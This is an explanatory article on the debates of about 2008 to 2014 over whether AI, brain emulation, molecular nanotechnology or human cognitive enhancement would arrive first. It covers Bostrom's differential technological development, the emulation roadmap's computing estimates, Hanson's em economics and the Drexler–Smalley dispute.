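# Which transformative technology comes first: how deep learning changed the expected order of AI, brain emulation, nanotechnology and human enhancement

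## The question of which technology comes first

A transformative technology is one that would change the economy and human power about as much as the industrial revolution did. Between about 2008 and 2014, a small community of writers on the long-term future argued over which such technology would arrive first, and which one should. Many of them worked at or near the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, or the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The four main candidates were artificial intelligence (AI) built from scratch, software copies of human brains, machinery that assembles products molecule by molecule, and humans with enhanced minds. None of these existed in a strong form. Over the following decade, large neural networks advanced much faster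 than neuroscience or nanotechnology, and most of those writers came to see AI as the likely first arrival.

### The four candidates

AI built from scratch means a program whose makers design or train its abilities without copying any particular brain. The argument that it would be transformative goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. He proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then find further improvements, and would quickly leave human intelligence far behind, as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) added that once one AI has mastered a field, its makers can load the same program or learned connection strengths into another, which then does not need the training. He used "superintelligence" for an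 intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and left open what it would be made of.

Whole brain emulation, informally called uploading, would be another way to create a digital mind. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop in May 2007, describes the basic idea as scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Uploading would matter economically because anyone with the file and a computer could copy a skilled worker. An upload on a fast machine would also think faster than the person it came from, which Bostrom counted as a weak form of superintelligence.

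Molecular manufacturing, or atomically precise manufacturing, means building products by positioning molecules under programmed control. Umbrello and Baum (2018) wrote in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* that it did not exist and might not be feasible, but that its effects could be dramatic if it were. They examined its possible effects on material wealth, the environment, military affairs, surveillance, AI and space travel. The worst fears were about devices that could build copies of themselves, since these could spread without a factory to make more of them.

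Cognitive enhancement means raising human mental ability by drugs, genetic selection, gene editing or brain implants. Weak forms such as coffee are already common, so the candidate here is enhancement strong enough to produce people well beyond the present human range. The philosopher Pearce described an extreme version in *The Biointelligence Explosion*. He expected humans to use narrow AI to edit their own genes, starting with single genes and moving on to hundreds. Each round of improvement would help with the next, until biological people became superintelligent.

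Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* covers AI, emulation and improved biological cognition as routes to a superior intellect, according to the summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*. Molecular manufacturing differs from these because it gives control over matter rather than a superior intellect. It belonged in the argument partly because it was a danger in its own right and partly because it would make some of the other technologies easier to build.

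### Why the order seemed to matter

Whichever technology came first would affect how quickly the others followed and how dangerous they were. Bostrom described several of these effects in a 2002 paper on existential risks, in a passage that Nielsen (2024) quotes and annotates in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would speed up nanotechnology so much that it would shorten the period in which dangerous self-copying devices existed without adequate defences. Developing nanotechnology first would help little, he thought, because it does almost nothing to make a superintelligence safer. The main exception he allowed was that if it is important to reach superintelligence through uploading, nanotechnology first might be better, since it would greatly help with uploading.

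Sandberg and Bostrom noted in the roadmap that AI might overtake emulation before anyone finished it. In a 2014 essay in The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that even partial progress on emulation would probably contribute to neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles found in the brain without copying any particular brain. Somebody who funded emulation to get emulated humans might therefore get a new kind of AI. He also expected enhanced humans to hasten machine superintelligence, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. He still favoured enhancing humans first, because a more competent generation would then be in charge of the transition.

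A preferred order of technologies is about which would be best to have first, while a predicted order is about which will arrive first. A person can consistently hope for enhanced humans first and expect AI first. In The Conversation, Bostrom stated a preference, calling enhancement "perhaps the most attractive path", but declined to make a prediction, saying that nobody knew which of the various routes to machine intelligence would get there first.

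A more recent case comes closer to the full combination. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), a blog post in favour of human intelligence amplification, reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, suggests amplification as a way, perhaps the main way, to escape a catastrophe from AI. The suggestion assumes that people have already delayed general AI for a while, which implies that AI would otherwise come first.

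Preferences can also distort predictions. In *AI versus human intelligence enhancement* (2009), an unsigned blog post, the writer imagines someone who is nervous about AI and would rather see humans scanned into computers and upgraded slowly until they are "super-smart". The writer wants to know whether this is possible before discussing whether it is desirable, because people get attached to attractive options that turn out to be impossible. The writer argues that simulating a messy biological brain accurately enough to preserve every accident of its biology takes far more computing power than the brain itself contains. By then, AI researchers would presumably have machines that powerful too. The writer does not claim that AI is easier or safer than enhancement, and would consider changing jobs if a safe and powerful enhancement technique turned up.

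### Differential technological development

If the order in which technologies arrive matters, someone may try to change it. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom called this differential technological development and argued for it from the limits of bans. If a feasible technology has large commercial potential, he wrote, probably nobody can prevent its development. The world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, so a ban can't be fully enforced unless the technology depends on rare materials or large plants. An imperfect ban may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal if the banned device can copy itself in the wild. People can still influence how fast technologies develop, and potentially their sequence. Bostrom therefore proposed holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that "ameliorate the hazards posed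 by other technologies". For nanotechnology, that meant deploying defences before many states or groups had the means of attack. For biotechnology, it meant speeding up work on vaccines, sensors and protective gear, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

Nielsen thinks the argument dismisses bans too quickly. He compares them to house locks, which are worth having even though they do not stop a determined burglar. He also doubts that a technology's commercial potential is fixed. Public opposition never stopped nuclear power as a whole, but it seems to have made some kinds of nuclear technology so expensive to develop that nobody pursued them.

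Nielsen was most surprised that in 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies "especially worth promoting", on the ground that it would reduce a broad range of other risks, including those from nanotechnology. The list also included intelligence augmentation, information technology and surveillance. Nielsen suspects few people today would classify work on superintelligence as protective. He points out that the conclusion follows only if superintelligence helps defenders at least as much as attackers, which nobody has shown. He also wonders whether the classification simply reflected what people were worried about. Around 2002 many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and few about AI, and by 2024 this had reversed.

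His other examples raise the same problem for the concept. Some well-informed people tell him that brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive, because they may put humans on a more equal footing with future AI. Others find them obviously offensive, because a company or a government could use them to dominate individuals. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who withholds it from the other side. Nielsen grants that the judgment is often reasonably clear for existing technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials. It gets hard for the long-run effects of new ones, which Bostrom invented the term to address. Nielsen still finds it at least plausible that protecting the world from other technologies will require superintelligence, so he does not simply reverse the 2002 list.

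The two kinds of order are connected, because calling a technology protective requires a forecast of how it will affect the others and roughly when they will arrive. Bostrom's case for early superintelligence assumed that dangerous nanotechnology was a real possibility on a similar timescale. Without that assumption, most of this particular case fails, even if Bostrom's values have not changed.

### Copying a brain and understanding one

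Much of the disagreement over the predicted order was about how much anyone would have to understand before building a mind. Emulation seemed attractive because it appeared to require so little understanding. Sandberg and Bostrom used terms from computer science to distinguish a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of those results.

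Sandberg and Bostrom also defined simulation and emulation strictly. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, I its input and O(t) its output, with x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with a state X(t) and rules F and G of its own, simulates the first if, starting from a closely matching state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if, in addition, F = f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The inner dynamics therefore have to match, whatever the output rule G. No model of a brain is likely to meet this standard exactly, because brains are probably chaotic, so tiny differences at the start would grow until the model and the brain diverged. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a looser target, a model whose errors are smaller than the noise already present in the brain.

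To build a brain emulation, the builder needs to know what the brain's parts are and how each one responds to signals from its neighbours, but not why a piece of cortex is organised as it is or how it produces thought. For example, if the brain binds concepts together through rhythmic firing, and the rhythm results from the low-level properties of neurons, then a correct model of the neurons will produce the rhythm even if nobody knew to look for it.

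The roadmap acknowledges that the hypothesis holds only if there is some level of detail below which the fine structure stops mattering, so that a simplified description of, say, a synapse can stand in for its full chemistry. Computers have such a level, which is why one machine can emulate another without modelling its electric currents. If brains lack one, as turbulent fluids do, emulation is infeasible. Sandberg and Bostrom also conceded that builders would in practice need some functional understanding to recognise which data are relevant and to test whether the model works.

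Reverse-engineering the brain is a different project, which involves discovering the brain's principles of operation and building AI on them. In The Conversation, Bostrom thought that this might not take a full theory. Researchers already knew that the brain is a neural network, that it learns by reinforcement (from reward) and that it processes perceptions in a hierarchy, and perhaps only a few more principles were missing. In 1998 he had made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would know enough by about 2012. He also described routes to AI that would draw very little on the brain. One started from mathematics. Another relied on massive computing power, for instance to evolve programs through trial and selection. He thought a great deal of hardware could partly substitute for insight on that route, and he disliked it because its builders could succeed without understanding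 what they had built.

### How the candidates looked around 2008

Observers at the time had little reason to expect AI to come first. Yudkowsky (2006), a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, mentioned the field's reputation for making huge promises and failing to deliver. In an October 2005 postscript to his 1998 paper, Bostrom saw no dramatic recent breakthrough in general AI, but noted that neuroscience was moving quickly and molecular nanotechnology was attracting more money and attention. In a March 2008 postscript he noticed somewhat more interest in general AI but still no major breakthrough, and he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. The systems that did work were narrow. IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, after years of engineering for that one game. Neural networks looked especially unpromising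 to anyone who remembered the 1990s, when Bostrom had written that the standard training method scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons. Then in late 2012 a much larger network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against about 26% for the runner-up. But that network only labelled photographs, and no system of those years could write a working program from a request in ordinary language.

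A survey from July 2008 gives some idea of how level the field looked. The Future of Humanity Institute was hosting a four-day conference in Oxford, which according to the Oxford Martin School's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) page brought together scholars from many disciplines to discuss topics that included nuclear terrorism, pandemics, supernovae and nanotechnology. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, report what happened when an informal questionnaire went round the participants. It asked for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The report does not state how many people answered. These are the medians for the technologies at issue here:

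| Cause of death before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Single biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Nanotechnology weapons and AI tied for the highest extinction risk of any single cause on the list, ahead of all wars at 4%. The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19%. Participants thought nanotechnology weapons were much more likely than AI to kill a million people. For AI, their estimates for a billion deaths and for extinction were the same, which suggests they thought an AI disaster that killed a billion people would probably kill everyone.

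These estimates are rough, and Sandberg and Bostrom asked readers to take them with a grain of salt. They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and they warned of several biases, including people's tendency to give higher totals when a question splits a risk into parts. The questionnaire did not ask when any technology would arrive. A 5% risk could mean that a technology is unlikely to arrive but deadly if it does, or that it is nearly certain to arrive and usually harmless. Equal risk estimates are therefore only indirect evidence that respondents had the same expectations about two technologies' arrival. The questionnaire did not list brain emulation or cognitive enhancement separately.

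When the organisers asked for advice to policymakers, the participants disagreed. Some proposed not funding nanotechnology, AI or cognitive enhancement at all. Others wanted crash programmes, so that the technologies would be in the right hands and could be used against other catastrophic risks.

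## The case that brain emulation would come first

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that emulation was easier to plan for than AI because it had a well-defined goal that engineers could apparently reach by extending existing technology. Planners could list what was missing and estimate the size of each gap. For AI, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote, "we do not have any clear metric of how far we are from success". Researchers in 2008 could not tell whether the field lacked a few ideas or hundreds.

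Emulation could be easier to measure than AI and still take longer. Predicting from the roadmap that emulation would arrive first also required believing that AI was a long way off. Sandberg and Bostrom did not argue that it was, but the economist Robin Hanson did.

### Scanning, translation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom divided the work into scanning a brain, translating the scan into a software model, and running the model. They assumed that the scan would destroy the brain, because scanning a living one looked much harder. Technicians would preserve the tissue, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. The thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, and participants at the 2007 workshop broadly agreed that the images would need to show details of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Electron microscopy seemed the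 only method sharp enough to trace synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. But it reveals little about their chemistry, and Sandberg and Bostrom did not know how much of a synapse's behaviour anyone could work out from its appearance.

In the translation step, software would clean up the images, trace every fibre from slice to slice and find the synapses. It would then identify each cell's type and estimate quantities such as the strength of each connection. This would produce a database of the brain's parts. Each part would need an update rule, which gives its next state from its present state and the signals that reach it. Because these rules are local, they do not require a theory of thought. To run the emulation, a computer would apply the rules to the database repeatedly while exchanging signals with a simulated body in simulated surroundings. The body and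 surroundings were expected to need only a small fraction of the computing power.

Nobody knew how much detail the database would need. John Fiala, one of the workshop participants, proposed a scale that runs from classic AI programs at level 1 to quantum physics at level 11. The finer levels need more computing power but less understanding, because the basic mechanics of molecules are well known and the functions of brain regions are not. More computing power can therefore partly make up for a lack of theory.

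In an informal poll, most participants thought levels 4 to 6 would be enough to emulate a brain. Level 4 is a spiking neural network, which models each neuron as a unit that fires when its inputs are strong enough. Level 5, electrophysiology, can divide each neuron into many compartments and follow the voltages and ion currents in each. Level 6 adds concentrations of the chemicals that cells use and make. Two participants suggested that the first emulations might need level 8 or 9, which track the states of individual protein complexes.

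### When the computers would be affordable

For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing power a human brain would need and when $1 million would buy it. At the spiking-network level, they assumed 10^11 neurons with 10^15 connections between them. Storing each connection takes about 8 bytes, so the whole network needs 8,000 terabytes, which they expected to be affordable by 2019. Each connection has to be updated 1,000 times a second, and each update takes about 10 operations, so the emulation needs 10^15 × 10^3 × 10 = 10^19 operations a second. The roadmap gives 10^18, apparently by mistake, but a factor of ten moves the date by only about four to six years.

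The hardware trend makes a bigger difference. Judging by supercomputers, a dollar bought ten times more computing power every 3.7 years. For ordinary computers, the same gain took about 6.4 years. The gap between the two trends widens as the target gets more distant:

| Level of detail | Operations per second | Year affordable at $1 million, faster trend | Year affordable at $1 million, slower trend |
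|---|---|---|---|
| 4: spiking network | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5: electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6: cell chemistry | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| 10: single molecules | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

Sandberg and Bostrom's rough conclusion from these figures was that full human emulations should be possible before the middle of the century if electrophysiological models are enough. But their table gives 2068 for that level of detail on the slower trend. A project with $1 billion to spend on computers could bring that forward by about 19 years, to 2049. The conclusion therefore also depends on either the faster trend or a very large budget. It fails if an emulation has to follow individual molecules. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, the physicist Richard Jones argued that it would have to, and that emulation was therefore infeasible.

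The blog post *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain* (2011) rejected the idea more broadly. It accepted that copyable minds would massively affect the economy, but saw no reason to think anyone would ever be able to scan a brain and make a functionally equivalent copy in software. Sandberg and Bostrom could not rule out that such copying is impossible, but they proposed testing on small pieces of nervous system whether there is any workable level of detail for emulation.

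The years in the table also cover only the computer. A laboratory that could afford the machine in 2033 would have nothing to run on it without a scan and a set of update rules. The nematode worm *C. elegans* was already an example of this in 2008. Computing power was clearly not the obstacle to emulating its 302 neurons, and biologists had published their complete wiring in 1986, but they still lacked detailed electrical measurements of the cells.

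### Sandberg's model of arrival dates

Six years later, Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, combined the requirements in one forecast. A Monte Carlo model repeats a calculation many times, each time drawing random values for whatever is uncertain. Sandberg generated 100,000 possible futures. Emulation arrives in each one when the slowest requirement is met:

T(emulation) = max(T(hardware), T(scanning), T(neuroscience))

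The model estimates the hardware date by picking a level of detail around electrophysiology, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a curve for computing power per dollar that eventually levels off. It assumes that serious work on scanning starts within the next 30 years and typically takes about ten years. The neuroscience starts at the same time, but its timing has a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

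The median arrival date for emulation was 2064. Half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% came before 2040. These figures assume that emulation is feasible and eventually arrives. In a fifth of the runs it never arrived, because computers never became good enough, though Sandberg warned against treating this as a serious estimate. Hanson, commenting on an earlier version, thought it very implausible that the cost of computing would soon stop falling permanently.

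The predicted dates for brain emulation depended a good deal on the hardware data and the trend fitted to it. An older dataset gave a median of 2059. When Sandberg fitted a steady exponential trend with no levelling off, the median moved to 2115, because such a curve misses the faster progress after 2000. The bottleneck also changed with the dataset. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of the main runs and neuroscience in 35%, but with the older dataset neuroscience was last in 51%.

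Sandberg said that in many ways the model merely combined his own guesses. He doubted that anyone could estimate how long the neuroscience would take, because researchers would have to work on it for a long time before they knew what kind of problem it was. Alstott (2014) argued in *Will We Hit a Wall?* that most emulation forecasts considered only a fraction of the technologies that emulation depends on, and that slow progress in any of the others could delay emulation.

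The model does not estimate when AI will arrive, so it does not predict which technology would come first. Bostrom's 2014 essay in The Conversation cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050, 14 years before Sandberg's median for emulation. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different people using different methods, and the survey did not exclude emulation as a route. Taken at face value, though, the figures suggest that AI would come first.

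### Hanson's prediction

Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had attended the 2007 workshop, did predict the order. When the roadmap appeared, he described emulation as the most likely route to artificial intelligence and the most likely cause of the next great jump in economic growth. He thought ordinary AI, in which people write or design the software, was progressing very slowly, based on experienced researchers' estimates of how far their own subfields had come. He concluded that at past rates the typical subfield would need two to four centuries to reach human-level ability, and that reaching it in most subfields would take even longer. Emulation needed only a good enough scanner, good enough models of cells and a big enough computer. In an interview with the MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, he described emulation as a standard way people might achieve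 human-level AI in the next century.

This estimate depends on what general intelligence consists of. In 2008 Hanson debated the question with Yudkowsky, then his co-blogger. According to Hanson's later post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute expected someone to design an architecture soon that would let an artificial mind grow quickly from very stupid to extremely smart. If one good architecture is enough, average progress across many subfields is a poor guide, because a breakthrough in one could change the rest. The average is a reasonable guide, and AI is far away, if human-level ability is a large collection of skills that people have to build separately. Hanson also had to assume that progress would not speed up much, which was easier to believe in 2008, before deep learning.

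In the MIT IDE interview, Hanson described his book *The Age of Em* (2016) as an analysis of what the world would be like, at least for a while, if emulations ("ems") were the first cheap human-level AI, though it is sometimes read as a prediction that they will be. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) summarises the economics, much of which comes from Hanson. As long as a skilled emulation can earn more than its computer costs to rent, someone profits by making another copy. Copying continues until wages fall to that rental cost, which may be below what a biological human needs to live. Meanwhile, the economy might double in size every few weeks.

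Hanson did not think ordinary AI would come long after emulations in calendar time. The world economy doubles about every 15 years, so three centuries of AI progress correspond to 20 doublings. If emulations arrive halfway through and the economy then doubles every month, the remaining ten doublings take ten months. But fast emulations could live through a career of a century or more in that time, so he thought the period was worth a book.

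Few other people predicted that emulation would come first. Bostrom did not say which technology would, and in *Superintelligence* he was confident that emulation would not succeed within about fifteen years. The roadmap's great advantage was that it listed the missing parts, but this also made an early success easier to rule out for emulation than for AI, where nobody had such a list.

AI specialists were even less interested. Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports that no respondents from the 100 most cited AI authors chose emulation, while 46% of those at conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) did. Respondents could choose several approaches, so choosing emulation did not mean expecting it to come first. Hanson was the main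 proponent of the strong view, and when GPT-3 was in the news, he still guessed that emulation was slightly more likely than AI to come first.

### Why some people preferred emulation first

A person could doubt that emulation would come first and still want to help it do so. Salamon argued for helping it in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman. She thought most goals a powerful AI might have would be fatal to humans, and that a race to build one would tempt developers to sacrifice safety for speed. Emulations are more familiar because they start as copies of people, with human values.

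Emulations could also give researchers more time to make AI safe. Salamon gave the example of the atomic bomb, on which the United States had a four-year lead. If a project with a similar lead ran emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed, they would have 4,000 years of working time before anyone caught up. Faster computers would speed up the researchers as well as the AI programs they were experimenting with, so the programs would be less likely to outpace them.

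Bostrom examined three supposed safety advantages of emulation in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, which *Superintelligence 27* summarises for a reading group. One was that people understand how human minds perform. Bostrom replied that they know much less about how a modified emulation would behave, whereas developers could design an AI to be understood. Another was that emulations would inherit human values. He answered that a copy might be able to do a job without being faithful enough to keep the original person's values, and that humans are often not very nice anyway.

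Shulman gives another reason to doubt that human values would last. A company could save a copy of an emulated worker at her most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, then delete that copy and reuse the computer. This could multiply output several times, but only if the worker accepts deletion. In a competitive market, emulations who accept it would crowd out those who don't. Shulman expected this to produce "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members readily sacrifice themselves for shared aims. The population could end up with values that few humans share, even though every copy might begin as a recognisable person.

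Shulman thought such superorganisms would be dangerous in war. Suppose two powers could each destroy the other with a first strike, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own population. People who care about their own survival would see that as a catastrophe. A superorganism could replace its dead members from saved copies, so it might accept the losses. A government could also staff its army and police with identical loyal copies and restart them before their opinions changed, which would make a permanent dictatorship possible. But resetting emulations could also help rivals keep a treaty. They could send joint teams of inspectors whose memories were reset after each inspection, so that neither side had to fear spying. Shulman advised selecting and testing the first emulations carefully, so that whatever grew from them stayed closer to human values.

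The third supposed advantage was a slower transition. Bostrom thought it unclear whether emulation would bring a slower transition than AI. Even if it did, he thought a slow transition would make competition between several powers more likely, which he considered bad. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, thought the speed would depend on when emulation arrived. If computers were still slow, the first emulations would be few and expensive and their impact would build up gradually, so early arrival was broadly safer. Sandberg's model supports this. If scanning or neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, computers may already be so cheap that $1 million pays for hundreds of emulations at once, or billions in the model's extreme runs.

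Eckersley and Sandberg also thought computer security would matter a great deal. If thieves can easily take over other people's processors, emulations are more likely to destabilise world politics. If owners can protect their machines, emulation looks comparatively safe, and developing it openly looks safer than developing it in secret.

Emulated researchers could design an AI faster than biological ones, so Salamon accepted that a world with emulations would not be stable. Bostrom called the later move from emulation to AI a second transition. He thought it should be less explosive than reaching AI directly, because the people managing it would already be numerous and fast, and that the group that led in emulation might be able to build AI without rivals close behind. He concluded that emulation would probably reduce the risk in the first transition, but that the second made the overall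 effect unclear. Salamon thought the odds were probably better with emulation, though she claimed only that the idea was worth investigating.

She was least certain whether anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation needs hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and progress in all three also speeds up brain-like AI. Bostrom had a similar concern. He thought neuromorphic AI would probably arrive before even a crude emulation with a distorted, only roughly human mind.

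Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* gives a reply from two supporters of emulation, Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene. They concluded that emulation research may not help AI very much, because it does not have to reveal the brain's algorithms. This follows from the original argument that builders can copy a brain without understanding it. But Sandberg and Bostrom's concession about functional understanding weakens the reply, and their roadmap lists the use of partial results in neuromorphic engineering, including for AI, among the reasons to do the research.

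Bostrom thought promoting emulation made more sense for people who doubted that humans could solve the problem of controlling AI, worried less about neuromorphic AI and a second transition, and expected emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time. If AI is decades ahead, there is little point in trying to change the order, because extra funding cannot help emulation overtake it.

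## The case that molecular nanotechnology would come first

Molecular manufacturing could have brought brain emulation forward by providing a finer way to scan brains and much cheaper computers to run the emulations. The American engineer Eric Drexler set out the idea of molecular manufacturing in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, later reissued as *Engines of Creation 2.0*. He started from the undisputed fact that living cells already contain machines that follow instructions to build things out of molecules.

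### From the ribosome to the assembler

Drexler's main example was the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. It reads a strand of RNA, much as an old machine tool reads punched tape, and links amino acids together in the order the strand specifies. Molecular biologists had taken ribosomes apart into more than fifty separate molecules, mixed the pieces in test tubes and got working ribosomes back. So molecular machinery can work outside a living cell, and complicated molecular machines can assemble themselves.

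Drexler expected engineers to reach general manufacturing through two generations of machines, the first made of designed proteins. In 1986 genetic engineers could get cells to produce any protein they could design, but they did not know how to design a chain of amino acids that would fold into a chosen shape, and a protein's shape determines what it does. Biochemists could not even predict the folded shapes of long natural proteins. Drexler thought this mattered less than it seemed, because engineers could choose chains that fold predictably, while natural proteins had not evolved to do so.

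Proteins make poor machine parts because they stop working when they dry out, freeze or get too hot. Drexler therefore wanted protein machines to build a second generation out of tougher materials such as diamond. His aim was the assembler, a programmable device that would hold a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on a workpiece until the two bonded, then repeat the step with the next molecule. An assembler could build solid objects because it could add material anywhere, whereas a ribosome can add only to the end of a chain.

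Drexler also answered objections from physics and biology. Heat makes molecules vibrate, but some cells copy DNA with less than one error in 100 billion operations, because their machinery proofreads the copy. Evolution never produced an assembler, but it works through small changes, and a cell cannot shut down its protein machinery while it installs a replacement. This explains why nature might lack assemblers even if they are possible, but it does not show that they would work. Biology provides strong evidence for protein machines and much weaker evidence for the diamond machines that were supposed to follow.

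### Why self-copying made it powerful and dangerous

An assembler that can build almost anything can build another assembler. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces Drexler's calculation of how fast the numbers would grow. He assumed a device of one billion atoms that places a million atoms a second, so it copies itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be about 68.7 billion devices. In less than a day they would weigh a ton. The calculation assumes that every device has all the raw material and energy it needs.

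Drexler's 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*, describes a factory instead of free-floating devices. In Freitas and Merkle's account of the design, small organic molecules enter from a solution, and the first machines sort and orient them. Ten stages of progressively larger machines then join small parts into bigger ones, producing an object of about one kilogram after roughly an hour. People later called this a nanofactory. It would not need to survive in the wild, but it could still make the parts for another nanofactory.

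Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a short review for a large charitable funder, lists performance figures that Drexler calculated. They include a production system that doubles its own capital stock in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours), compared with about 15 years for the world economy, and a computer that performs 10^16 instructions per second per watt. If the computing figure is right, and one instruction does about as much work as one operation in Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, a brain emulation would need about 100 watts at the spiking-network level and about a megawatt at the electrophysiological level.

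Drexler also proposed a disassembler, which would take an object apart a few atoms at a time and record what it removed. That record could serve as the scan for a brain emulation, and cheap computing would help AI as well. Even if nanotechnology had come only slightly earlier than the other technologies, it might have determined when they arrived.

The same properties made molecular nanotechnology frightening. In the scenario known as grey goo, self-copying machines outcompete living things and consume the Earth's resources. By the time of Open Philanthropy's review, Drexler held that this could not happen by accident, because someone would have to design such machines deliberately. He and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small non-profit group, thought other dangers were more likely and would come sooner. A country or terrorist group with one nanofactory could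 make more of them, then mass-produce weapons from common materials. The review singled out new kinds of drones and easily made centrifuges for enriching uranium. Phoenix also thought that one country might attack another to stop it from getting the technology. As a precaution, Drexler suggested building nanofactories that could make only a limited range of products, excluding weapons.

### Who expected it early

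Drexler wrote in 1986 that assemblers and the technologies around them would "sweep the world within ten to fifty years". The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) quotes Phoenix as having "very little doubt" that the technology would arrive within three decades, and reports that he thought it might take only ten years.

His organisation soon committed to dates. *Predicting the Future*, an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) in about 2006, gives the Center's projection as "likely by 2015, and almost certainly by 2020". About two years later, IEET's *CRN at Five Years Old* moved the dates back by roughly five years. The writer was still encouraged, because mainstream scientists had apparently moved from "never" to "perhaps around 2030 or so", and the gap between their estimates and the Center's was shrinking.

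| Forecast | Expected arrival |
|---|---|
| Drexler, 1986 | Between 1996 and 2036 |
| Phoenix, 2003 | By 2033, perhaps as early as 2013 |
| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, about 2006 | Likely by 2015, almost certainly by 2020 |
| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, about 2008 | By 2015–2020, almost certainly by 2020–2025 |
| Drexler and Phoenix, in Open Philanthropy's 2015 review | Possible within a decade, given heavy investment and agreement on how to proceed |

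Between 2003 and 2015, the most optimistic estimate stayed about ten years in the future. All the dates the Center gave have passed without anyone building a nanofactory, while Drexler's original range ends in ten years.

Other groups were more cautious. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, and the research organisation Battelle published a *Technology Roadmap for Productive Nanosystems* in 2007. It described possible routes from existing laboratory methods to programmable manufacturing. Scientific American's *Nanotechnology's Future* forecast "molecular nanosystems" after 2015–2020, but it used the term for networks of molecules and larger molecular structures, a much broader category than nanofactories.

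None of these forecasts compared nanotechnology directly with AI, so the order has to come from comparing separate forecasts. AI researchers later gave human-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2050, and Sandberg's median for emulation was 2064. The Center's dates for nanotechnology were decades earlier than both, so someone who believed all three forecasts would have expected nanotechnology first.

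Bostrom's 2002 paper, which Nielsen annotates, ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly from most to least probable, and put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology at the top. Bostrom did not predict that nanotechnology would come first, however, and in the paper he preferred that superintelligence come first.

### The dispute with Smalley and the official reviews

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon. In 2001 Smalley argued that an assembler would need fingers, and that fingers made of atoms would be too fat and too sticky. A chemical reaction involves several atoms in a very small space, so a machine that controlled all of them would need more fingers than could fit. Some atoms would also stick to the fingers and could not be released.

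The two men debated this in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes build molecules precisely without them. His machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, and ordinary chemistry would form the bond. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but objected that enzymes work in water, which rules out many of the materials Drexler wanted to make. He asked what chemistry the machines would use without water. Drexler answered that mechanical positioning could replace the enzyme's watery surroundings and referred him to the calculations in *Nanosystems*, but Smalley did not think calculations were enough.

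Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler had not proposed. Smalley's second question was harder to answer without an experiment, and there was none to cite. Nobody Open Philanthropy interviewed suggested that the exchange had settled whether the technology was feasible.

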